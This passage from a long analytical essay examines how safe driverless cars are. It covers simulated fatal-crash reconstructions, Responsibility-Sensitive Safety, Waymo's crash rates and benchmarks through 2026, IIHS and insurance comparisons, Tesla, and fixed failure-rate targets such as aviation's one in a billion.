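Minor crashes might also help predict fatal ones. The website Driverless Future says the largest flaw in the usual mileage argument is that it treats fatal and non-fatal crashes as unrelated. A car that is much better than humans at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so data on minor crashes from a few million miles should be evidence about its fatal crash rate. The site concedes that the relationship may differ between humans and machines, but finds it hard to see why a car would have far fewer injury crashes and yet many more fatal ones.

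Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt such links. They say of disengagements that the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident probably doesn't hold in difficult, rare cases. The same reasoning applies to minor crashes. Good braking in ordinary traffic prevents many scrapes, but it may not help with a wrong-way driver at night.

Waymo's results through June 2026 allow a partial test of using injury crashes to predict serious ones. Over the same distance, average human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, of which 58, or one in 18, would have caused serious injury or death. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes. At the human ratio, ten of them would have been serious, but three were. If that ratio applied to Waymo, a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time, so extrapolating from injury crashes made Waymo look more dangerous than it was.

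The human ratio doesn't apply to Waymo because Waymo's mix of crashes is different. Front-to-rear collisions account for about one in six injury crashes in the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's. Many of these collisions happen at low speed and rarely kill anyone.

The same ratio may err in the opposite direction for deaths. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe described earlier are probably two of Waymo's three serious crashes, whereas roughly one in ten serious crashes would be fatal for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern. But the Tempe death, which followed an impact from a third vehicle, has little to do with how often Waymo's cars have minor crashes. The optimistic claim has held so far for serious injuries, but there is too little evidence to judge it for deaths.

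### Replaying fatal crashes

Researchers can reconstruct fatal crashes and test in simulation whether the software would have avoided them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Chandler lies partly within the area where Waymo was running its driverless service. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who would use its work or why, reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records.

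The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. They distinguished the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react to it. For example, a driver who turns left across another's path is the initiator.

Putting the software in the original car's position would have made some crashes too easy to avoid. If the human had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit might have reached the junction after the danger had passed. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if the Waymo took no evasive action. The other driver never reacted in the simulation. They ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

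The software avoided the crash in all 52 initiator cases by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for adequate gaps, without emergency maneuvers. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and reduced the severity of four more. In the most successful of those four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. The other three crashes were unchanged because in each one another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

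The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Initiators in fatal crashes have, by definition, done something surprising, and many had run a red light or drifted off the road. A car that reliably obeys the rules avoids these crashes almost automatically. The responder role is a harder test, but with 39 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths.

A follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), compared Waymo's software with a modeled human who is sober and always watching the hazard, a standard no real driver meets all the time. In the 16 responder cases that needed emergency action, the software avoided 12 crashes and the modeled human avoided 10. The modeled human approached each conflict in the same way and at the same speed as the Waymo, so the comparison covers only the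 last moments. The two-case difference is small and suggests that much of the software's advantage over the drivers who had crashed comes from paying attention and driving at a sensible speed.

The Chandler simulations cannot give a crash rate, because they include only situations in which human drivers had fatal crashes. They leave out any new kind of crash that the software might cause, for example by stopping where no human would. The simulations also cover only 72 of the 107 crashes. They omit the rest because records were missing, the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour, or the vehicles were too different from Waymo's. Waymo ran the tests in its own simulator, with one reconstruction per crash.

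Road results can now provide a check on the simulations. The table compares the share of simulated crashes that the software avoided, in either role, with the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports through June 2026.

| Crash type | Avoided in the Chandler simulations | Reduction in injury crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 (100%) | 93% |
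| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 (100%) | 97% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 (100%) | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% |

The comparison is rough because the simulations used fatal crashes in one suburb and software from February 2021, while the road results cover all injury crashes in five areas and many later releases. Still, in both, the software does very well where the danger is running a light or leaving the lane, and much less well where another driver hits the car from behind. If the simulator had greatly overstated the software's performance at intersections, five years of driving would probably have revealed it.

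The simulations included only the first two parties to collide, so they missed crashes that reach a car after an earlier impact. On the road, Waymo has reduced injuries from these secondary crashes by 59%, compared with 82% overall. The fatal crash in Dallas, where another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's path, was a secondary crash, as was the one that led to Cruise losing its permit.

### Proving that the rules are safe

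A mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, however rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that turns common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken" into formulas. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one.

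The simplest formula gives the safe distance behind another car. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its minimum braking and B is the front car's maximum braking. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

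Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are traveling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The safe distance is then about 22 meters, or 71 feet.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond within time ρ and then brake at rate b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too short, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again. When several cars are nearby, the rear car calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

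The guarantee depends on the values chosen for the formula. If the front car hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly, the formula's last term vanishes and the safe distance rises to 33 meters. A car following at 22 meters could then crash despite obeying the rule. Treating every moving car as if it were stationary would prevent this but make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Liu and Feng point out that rarity affects proofs too, because such assumptions are hard to verify in every rare situation.

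The proof also assumes that the speeds and distances are correct, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the sensors miss. To cover perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on separate sensing systems, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data could support a target of one death per billion hours. This much data could be enough because, if two systems each make a dangerous error once in about 30,000 hours and their errors are unrelated, both would do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that the assumption of unrelated errors can fail badly for software, and thick fog can impair cameras and lasers together.

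It can even be hard to say which behavior a proof should require. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that is correct depends on who else it endangers. RSS requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but applying this rule requires a good prediction of what everyone nearby will do. Sometimes the car has no escape, as in one of the Chandler crashes that the simulations left unchanged, where another vehicle hit it from behind while it was stopped at a red light.

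## What the crash record to 2026 shows

The most important evidence is how often driverless cars crash in ordinary service, and simulations and disengagements are substitutes for it. In the United States, almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo, the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Its latest release, announced on September 24, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's cars have passed six nines for injury crashes but, according to an outside study, fall just short for police-reportable crashes, which are the most natural reading of the target.

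### Waymo's own figures

The table gives the rates on Waymo's safety page. The counts and 95% intervals follow from those rates and the percentage reductions Waymo reports.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's nines | Human nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
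| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 13 | 0.05 (0.03–0.08) | 1.06 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Chance alone can't explain these differences. The reduction in injury crashes is 82%, with an interval of roughly 79% to 85%. The estimate has also been stable over time. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a team at Waymo, found 80% over the first 7.1 million miles, and Alvarez reported 82% for the data through March 2026, although Waymo changed its benchmark during that period.

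The figure of eight nines for serious injuries is much less certain because it is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 7.5 to 8.6 nines. The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious and lists the crash as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. But average human drivers would have had 58 such crashes over the same distance, so even three more serious-injury crashes would leave a reduction of 90%.

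Comparing the two airbag rows shows that the Waymo's own airbags went off in only 13 of its 80 airbag crashes, whereas in the human benchmark about two thirds of the vehicles in airbag crashes had an airbag go off. In the rest of Waymo's airbag crashes, airbags went off only in another vehicle, as we would expect if other drivers usually ran into the Waymo. Of the 80 crashes, 34 were front-to-rear collisions and only 12 happened at intersections, where human drivers would have had 241.

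More recent data are available for California, where the state regulator counts every contact, however minor. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about ten in the previous quarter. That is 5.2 nines, but no human benchmark includes such minor contacts. In about 41% of the collisions Waymo reports to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both parties' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

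### What the federal reports include

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, a company running driverless cars had to report any crash that damaged property. Now, a crash that hurts nobody generally has to be reported only if the damage exceeds $1,000, unless the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

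Because of the change, total counts from before and after June 2025 can't be compared. The change doesn't affect the outcomes in the table, because companies must still report every alleged injury and every airbag deployment. Waymo (2025) announced in its release notes that it would stop comparing all property-damage crashes with a human benchmark, because no human data follow the new rule. Even before the change, Kusano and colleagues had called their property-damage result inconclusive because they could not find a human benchmark with the same reporting threshold.

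Waymo had also removed police-reported crashes from its page a few months earlier, though it left them in the downloadable files. It said it did this because police in California record too few crashes without injuries, and the San Francisco figures below show that this is a real problem. But Waymo's advantage was also smaller for police-reported crashes, at 55% over 7.1 million miles compared with 80% for injuries, so readers who see only the page get the more favorable comparisons.

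### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and counts crashed vehicles. It then adjusts the result for where its cars drive within each county, and adjusts the injury figures for unreported crashes.

The first adjustment divides the map into cells of about half a square mile. If wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in cell i, and rᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

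Σ wᵢ × rᵢ.

Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles, but a robotaxi that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 3.4.

In data through July 2024, this weighting raised the benchmark by 29% for injury crashes, 22% for police-reported crashes and 18% for airbag crashes. The weighting is sound in principle because robotaxis go where riders are. Waymo's researchers designed the method, but the company publishes its mileage and the benchmark's crashes for each cell, so others can repeat the calculation.

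Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then than people do, adjusting for time of day would raise the human benchmark further.

The age of the human crash data makes little difference to the comparison. The files from September 2025 use human crashes from 2022, but the national involvement rate hardly changed from 2022 to 2024. Road deaths per mile fell more, by about 17% from 2022 to 2025. If serious injuries fell as much, human drivers would have had 48 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo's three would be 94% fewer, instead of 95%.

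The adjustment for unreported crashes is larger. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Some correction is necessary because Waymo has to report any alleged injury. The size of the correction is uncertain because the 32% is a national estimate drawn from several sources, with no confidence interval, and reporting habits differ between cities.

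Waymo applies no reporting correction to airbag crashes, and the reduction for these is also 82%. The correction for injuries therefore can't be the main reason for Waymo's good results.

Waymo's page also gives two figures, 60% and 69.7%, for the share of *property-damage* crashes that go unreported, and attributes both to the same NHTSA study. The second may be a misprint for 59.7%. The difference would matter for a benchmark of all crashes, since adjusting for unreported crashes multiplies the police-reported count by 2.5 at 60% and by 3.3 at 69.7%. It doesn't affect the outcomes in the table.

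### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. These empty trips lower the robotaxis' injury rate without any improvement in driving.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using federal reports from all operators. Among 167 driverless crashes serious enough to compare with police-reported ones, somebody was hurt in 14% of crashes involving an empty robotaxi and 44% involving an occupied one. The share across all 167 crashes was 28%, against 66% for human-driven vehicles. Counting only occupied robotaxis narrowed that gap by about 42%. This comparison is imperfect because a car carrying a rider may travel on different roads and at different speeds from one returning to a depot.

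If all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as the occupied ones in Jang's sample, its injury rate would rise by 56%, to 1.05 per million miles. The next table combines this increase with the removal of each of Waymo's adjustments, using the 29% location effect from 2024.

| Version of the injury comparison | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
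| Without weighting by location | 0.67 | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| As if every Waymo carried someone | 1.05 | 3.77 | 72% |
| All three changes | 1.05 | 1.99 | 47% |

The last row is harsher on Waymo than the evidence warrants, because a fair benchmark needs some allowance for location and reporting. Waymo's rate in that row is still about half the human rate. The claim that Waymo has reached six nines is less secure than the claim that it is safer than human drivers, because if every car had been occupied, Waymo would have had almost exactly one injury crash per million miles.

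Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injuries. This is a good reply to the suspicion that empty cars explain the whole 82% drop in injuries, because it shows that the fleet has far fewer violent collisions. But it doesn't show that better driving accounts for the entire drop.

Empty miles, including the trip to pick up each rider, also add traffic. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no rider, so each mile with a rider required 1.92 miles of driving. At that ratio, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles of passenger travel, 66% fewer than people driving themselves at the benchmark rate. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so a comparison with them would show a reduction closer to the published figure.

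### An outside count of police-reportable crashes

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by auto insurers, removed from Waymo's total the crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, instead of adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal reports from all companies running Level 4 cars, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, and merging them left 977 incidents. The researchers then read the narratives and cut the total to 736 by excluding incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which a human was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car.

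For each crash, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. This condition matters because a light scrape can break a sensor that costs more than the usual $1,000 reporting threshold. A crash in which an airbag deployed always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally didn't. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any crash on which no two agreed.

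The study counts 80 crashes judged reportable and another 79 judged possibly reportable. Waymo's cars had 64 of these 159 crashes while driving without a human driver. The comparison with human drivers uses police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
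| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| Total | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million miles is 5.9 nines, compared with 5.4 for the human drivers. The interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.99 to 1.64, so a true rate of one per million is only just compatible with the data. Austin's two crashes are too few to draw a conclusion from.

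Whether Waymo reached six nines depends on how many of the 64 crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Teoh and colleagues were confident that 25 would have been. Counting only those gives 0.5 per million miles, or 6.3 nines. Waymo met the target if at least 15 of the 39 doubtful crashes would have gone unreported. Counting all 372 driverless incidents in the sample instead gives 7.4 per million miles, or 5.1 nines.

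The comparison with human drivers is more robust. The overall human rate is weighted by human miles, which are heavily concentrated in Los Angeles and Phoenix. Weighting the four areas by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the human rate to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The coding is more open to question, because the companies write the narratives. Teoh and colleagues checked it against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found for 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes reached the police, but their own numbers don't support this. The third group is so large that its 16% is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with signs of police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted.

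Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless incidents gives about 83 crashes with police involvement, or 1.7 per million miles, which would still be 59% below the human rate. This comparison is probably too hard on Waymo, since officers may stop at the scene of a robotaxi's minor scrape without writing a report.

Jang used a language model to answer a similar question, and it classified 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. Scaling up Waymo's count to match the higher percentage gives a rate of about 1.6 and a reduction of 61%. Jang also shows how a company's wording can affect the way crashes are coded. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven of them from the narrative alone.

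The study isn't wholly independent of Waymo. The company supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had previously worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such comparisons. But IIHS paid for the work, and its staff chose the method and judged the crashes. An error in the mileage could hardly explain the result, because Waymo would have to have driven less than a third of the distance it reported.

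### Which crashes remain

Waymo's cars rarely run into the back of another vehicle. In the IIHS sample they did so twice in two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but with so few crashes that difference could be chance. The researchers thought Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes.

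Cyclists were an apparent exception, with a crash rate 19% above that of human drivers. This estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from about 60% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's much larger data set to June 2026 has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

Jang compared the shares of different crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. A smaller share doesn't prove a lower rate, because another kind of crash might have become more common. But Waymo's rates of intersection and single-vehicle crashes have also fallen.

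Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) seem to have found the opposite in a matched comparison of about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles and 35,000 of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but almost twice as likely when turning and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. As Jang notes, the data mix driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so the result may not apply to robotaxis. It is still a reason to want mileage broken down by lighting and maneuver, which nobody publishes.

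### Why San Francisco shows both 35% and 90%

In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS study finds 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Much of the gap is because the two figures measure different outcomes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS study finds rates in San Francisco of 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of about three quarters.

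The low figure for all crashes probably reflects missing police reports. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human total in San Francisco, but 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. Either San Francisco's crashes are unusually harmful or, as Waymo suggests in its release notes, the police there record relatively few crashes without injuries. With Austin's injury share, the human rate would have been 3.1 instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would have been 50%. With Phoenix's share, the reduction would have been 64%, though Arizona's reporting threshold was only $300, so Phoenix's data include more minor crashes. Because there were just 25 Waymo crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58% even against the published human rate.

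That leaves the difference between 75% and 90% for injuries. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of 3.6. The IIHS figure covers an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, whereas Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself during those years. Waymo's benchmark also gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

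Waymo's own rate is also higher on its page, at 0.67 compared with 0.31 in the IIHS study. The page counts every alleged injury, including minor ones that Teoh and colleagues left out. Comparing the page's rate with the lowest human rate, 1.27, mixes the two methods in the way least favorable to Waymo, but Waymo's rate is still 47% lower.

For injury crashes, Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets where its cars drive, but the IIHS figure is less likely to be over-corrected. Both are consistent with a reduction of between 75% and 90%. The 35% reduction for all police-reportable crashes is probably too low.

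### Comparisons with better drivers

Critics object that the average driver is too easy a standard. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding, and many who drive old cars. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", but they defend the comparison because it shows how people actually drive. No public data source records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which Waymo would need to know to calculate a rate for them.

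Insurance claims allow a partial test because insurers know each car's age. Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million rider-only miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with the newest human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

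These percentages imply that the newest cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so newer vehicles explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims measure the harm a driver causes more closely than crash counts do, since a driver who is hit from behind at a red light is rarely liable. This may be why the reductions are larger than in the IIHS study. But a company whose cars record every crash from several angles can dispute a claim more easily than an ordinary driver can, which would lower its claim count without preventing any crashes.

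Ride-hail drivers are another useful benchmark, because they drive similar trips in similar places. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared them with driverless cars in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than the ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's had significantly more. The Waymo data were still limited, but the difference between the two companies shows that one company's record can't be generalized to all driverless cars.

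### Freeways, weather and remote help

Waymo's record provides little evidence about freeway safety. Its benchmark excludes freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and resumed more than two months later, at the end of July. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements in the IIHS areas, so they are a sizable part of ordinary driving.

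The comparison also includes no snow driving, for either self-driving cars or humans. There is only a little evidence on rain. Two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, about 3%, happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes.

Another objection is that humans help the cars. Waymo's remote staff answered 161,824 requests in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, or about one every 206 miles. Counting each request as a failure would give the software 2.3 nines. Waymo replies that its staff give the car information about confusing scenes while the car does the driving, and that an outside auditor found the program in line with industry practice.

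This reply is convincing for crash rates. A passenger or pedestrian cares how often the whole service causes harm, and the crash record measures the whole service. Remote help also differs from a test driver's supervision, because it usually begins when the car detects that it needs help. A remote worker can't prevent a mistake that the car will make within half a second. But the record doesn't show how safe the software would be without the staff, or whether the service would stay as safe if each employee had to help many more cars.

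Waymo's count also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash won't appear in the comparison. Such crashes are also left out when human drivers cause them, so the exclusion biases the result only if robotaxis cause more of them than humans do. The federal reports include some of these crashes, since companies must report any to which their car allegedly contributed.

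### Tesla

Tesla's supervised system and its robotaxis should be assessed separately. Owners supervise Full Self-Driving while it drives, so its crash rate measures the software and the driver together and can't show how much each contributes to safety.

The federal order also covers crashes with driver-assistance systems engaged, but it doesn't require Tesla to report how far owners have driven with the system on, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Tesla publishes its own figures for the distance between collisions, but they aren't comparable with Waymo's because owners choose when to use the system, and many of the miles are on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and the insurance data suggest that this alone reduces claims by 14% to 20%. To make a fair comparison, Tesla would have to publish miles and crashes by road type and compare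 them with those of recent cars on the same roads.

Even a fair comparison would show only that supervised driving is safe. IIHS warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that many drivers put too much trust in systems that need supervision.

Tesla's robotaxis are hard to judge because they have driven so few unsupervised miles. By July 2026, Tesla had reported 380,000 such miles with no "notable incidents", a distance Waymo's fleet drives in about 16 hours. At Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, where Tesla's service began, average drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and a 29% chance of having none. A fleet as safe as Waymo's in Austin would have an 82% chance of having none, so a record without injuries could come from either.

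Tesla would need about 920,000 unsupervised miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its robotaxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in Austin. A growing fleet could drive that far fairly soon. But miles with a safety monitor aboard can't count toward the total, because the monitor may prevent crashes that the car would otherwise have had.

### Companies without public mileage

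Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company gave them enough mileage data. Cruise had 50 police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, 41 of them without a driver, and Zoox, which Amazon owns, had ten. Zoox's cars crashed about as often as human drivers if they drove 2.5 million miles in that time, but met six nines if they drove ten million. California's old test reports give part of the distance, but the crashes happened in several states and under different kinds of supervision.

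Crash reports without mileage can still show whether a car tends to strike others or be struck. One method, called quasi-induced exposure, assumes that how often cars are hit from behind depends mostly on how much they drive, so the number of times a fleet is struck can be used in place of its mileage. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking to being struck is exactly one, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang finds a ratio of 0.12, or about one strike for every eight times they are struck.

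The ratio is similar, at 0.14, if the largest operator is left out, but the interval then runs from zero to 0.45. The ratio would also be misleadingly low for a car that often gets hit from behind because it brakes abruptly. And because it covers only rear-end crashes, a fleet could have a low ratio and still crash too often at intersections. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes in the IIHS study, compared with 17% of Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage we can't tell whether it had more of them per mile.

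Even less is known about the Chinese operators. Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide carry passengers in driverless cars in Chinese cities, where the American crash-reporting order doesn't apply. Comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers would require mileage and crash reports that use consistent definitions, and a human benchmark for the same streets. American figures can't serve as that benchmark because traffic, roads and police reporting differ.

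The American gap would be easier to close. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require national reports of miles by month, location and whether a human was supervising, much as California now requires mileage reports from commercial services. They also want a single record for each crash, with injuries rated on the scale police already use. They warn that without these changes, researchers will have to keep reading crash narratives one by one, which will become impractical as fleets grow.

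## Targets stated as a failure rate

By the IIHS count, Waymo's cars have slightly more than one police-reportable crash per million miles, so they narrowly miss a fixed target of six nines. They easily meet a target of beating human drivers, because they crash 68% less often. The two targets rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

### A fixed number or a comparison

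The argument for a fixed number has three premises:

1. There is a rate of harm from machines that people should tolerate, however well or badly humans drive.
2. Somebody can say what that rate is.
3. Engineers can design a car to meet it and check that it does.

The argument for a comparison has four:

1. Society already lives with the harm that human drivers cause.
2. Self-driving cars replace human driving.
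3. If they cause less harm than the driving they replace, total harm falls.
4. Regulators should allow a change that reduces total harm.

A fixed target has the advantage that it doesn't change when human drivers' death rate does. The American road death rate fell from 1.33 per 100 million miles in 2022 to 1.10 in 2025. If a car was 10% safer than human drivers in 2022, the same car would have been 9% more dangerous than human drivers in 2025.

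But a fixed limit doesn't adjust for how dangerous the roads are. By Waymo's benchmarks, a limit of one injury crash per million miles requires a car to have 49% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 85% fewer in San Francisco. A car with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would fail, even though it would have 78% fewer than human drivers there.

The weakest premise in the argument for a comparison is that self-driving cars replace human driving mile for mile. In California, Waymo's cars drive 1.92 miles for each mile with a rider. Even if all the riders would otherwise have driven themselves, Waymo's crash rate per mile would have to be 48% below theirs for total crashes to fall. The required reduction is larger if some riders would have taken a bus, and smaller if they would have taken a human-driven taxi, which also drives empty between fares. Waymo's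 reported reductions are large enough to meet the 48% requirement, but a crash rate only 20% below that of human drivers would not be enough.

### Where the fixed numbers come from

The most famous number is aviation's one in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each "catastrophic failure condition" in a large aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This means a system failure that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. They wanted a new design to do no worse, which left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard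 proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10^−6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour.

The figure therefore applies to one failure condition at a time and leaves out accidents with other causes, such as pilot error. The FAA writes that its values are not "accident-rate goals or expectations". Applying the figure to all fatal car crashes would set a limit of one per billion hours, which is 100 times lower than the rate the Concorde regulators allowed for all system failures combined.

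ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, limits random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, gives the limits as 10 failures per billion hours for the most safety-critical functions (level D) and 100 for the two levels below. According to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018), the revised standard treats the rate as an average over the product's operating life. The limits exclude design errors, such as Texas Instruments' example of a car designed with square wheels. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. So a car could meet every hardware limit and still run red lights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise argue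 that bad driving decisions can make even the most "functionally safe" car crash.

Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A footnote gives an "indicative" figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

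In its guidance, the JRC, the European Commission's research service, describes the figure as an example for bringing automated vehicles to market. It notes that the underlying data don't reflect the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles, which manufacturers must consider where data on it exist. It also suggests that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice. The March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds requirements for automated valet parking but leaves the footnote unchanged.

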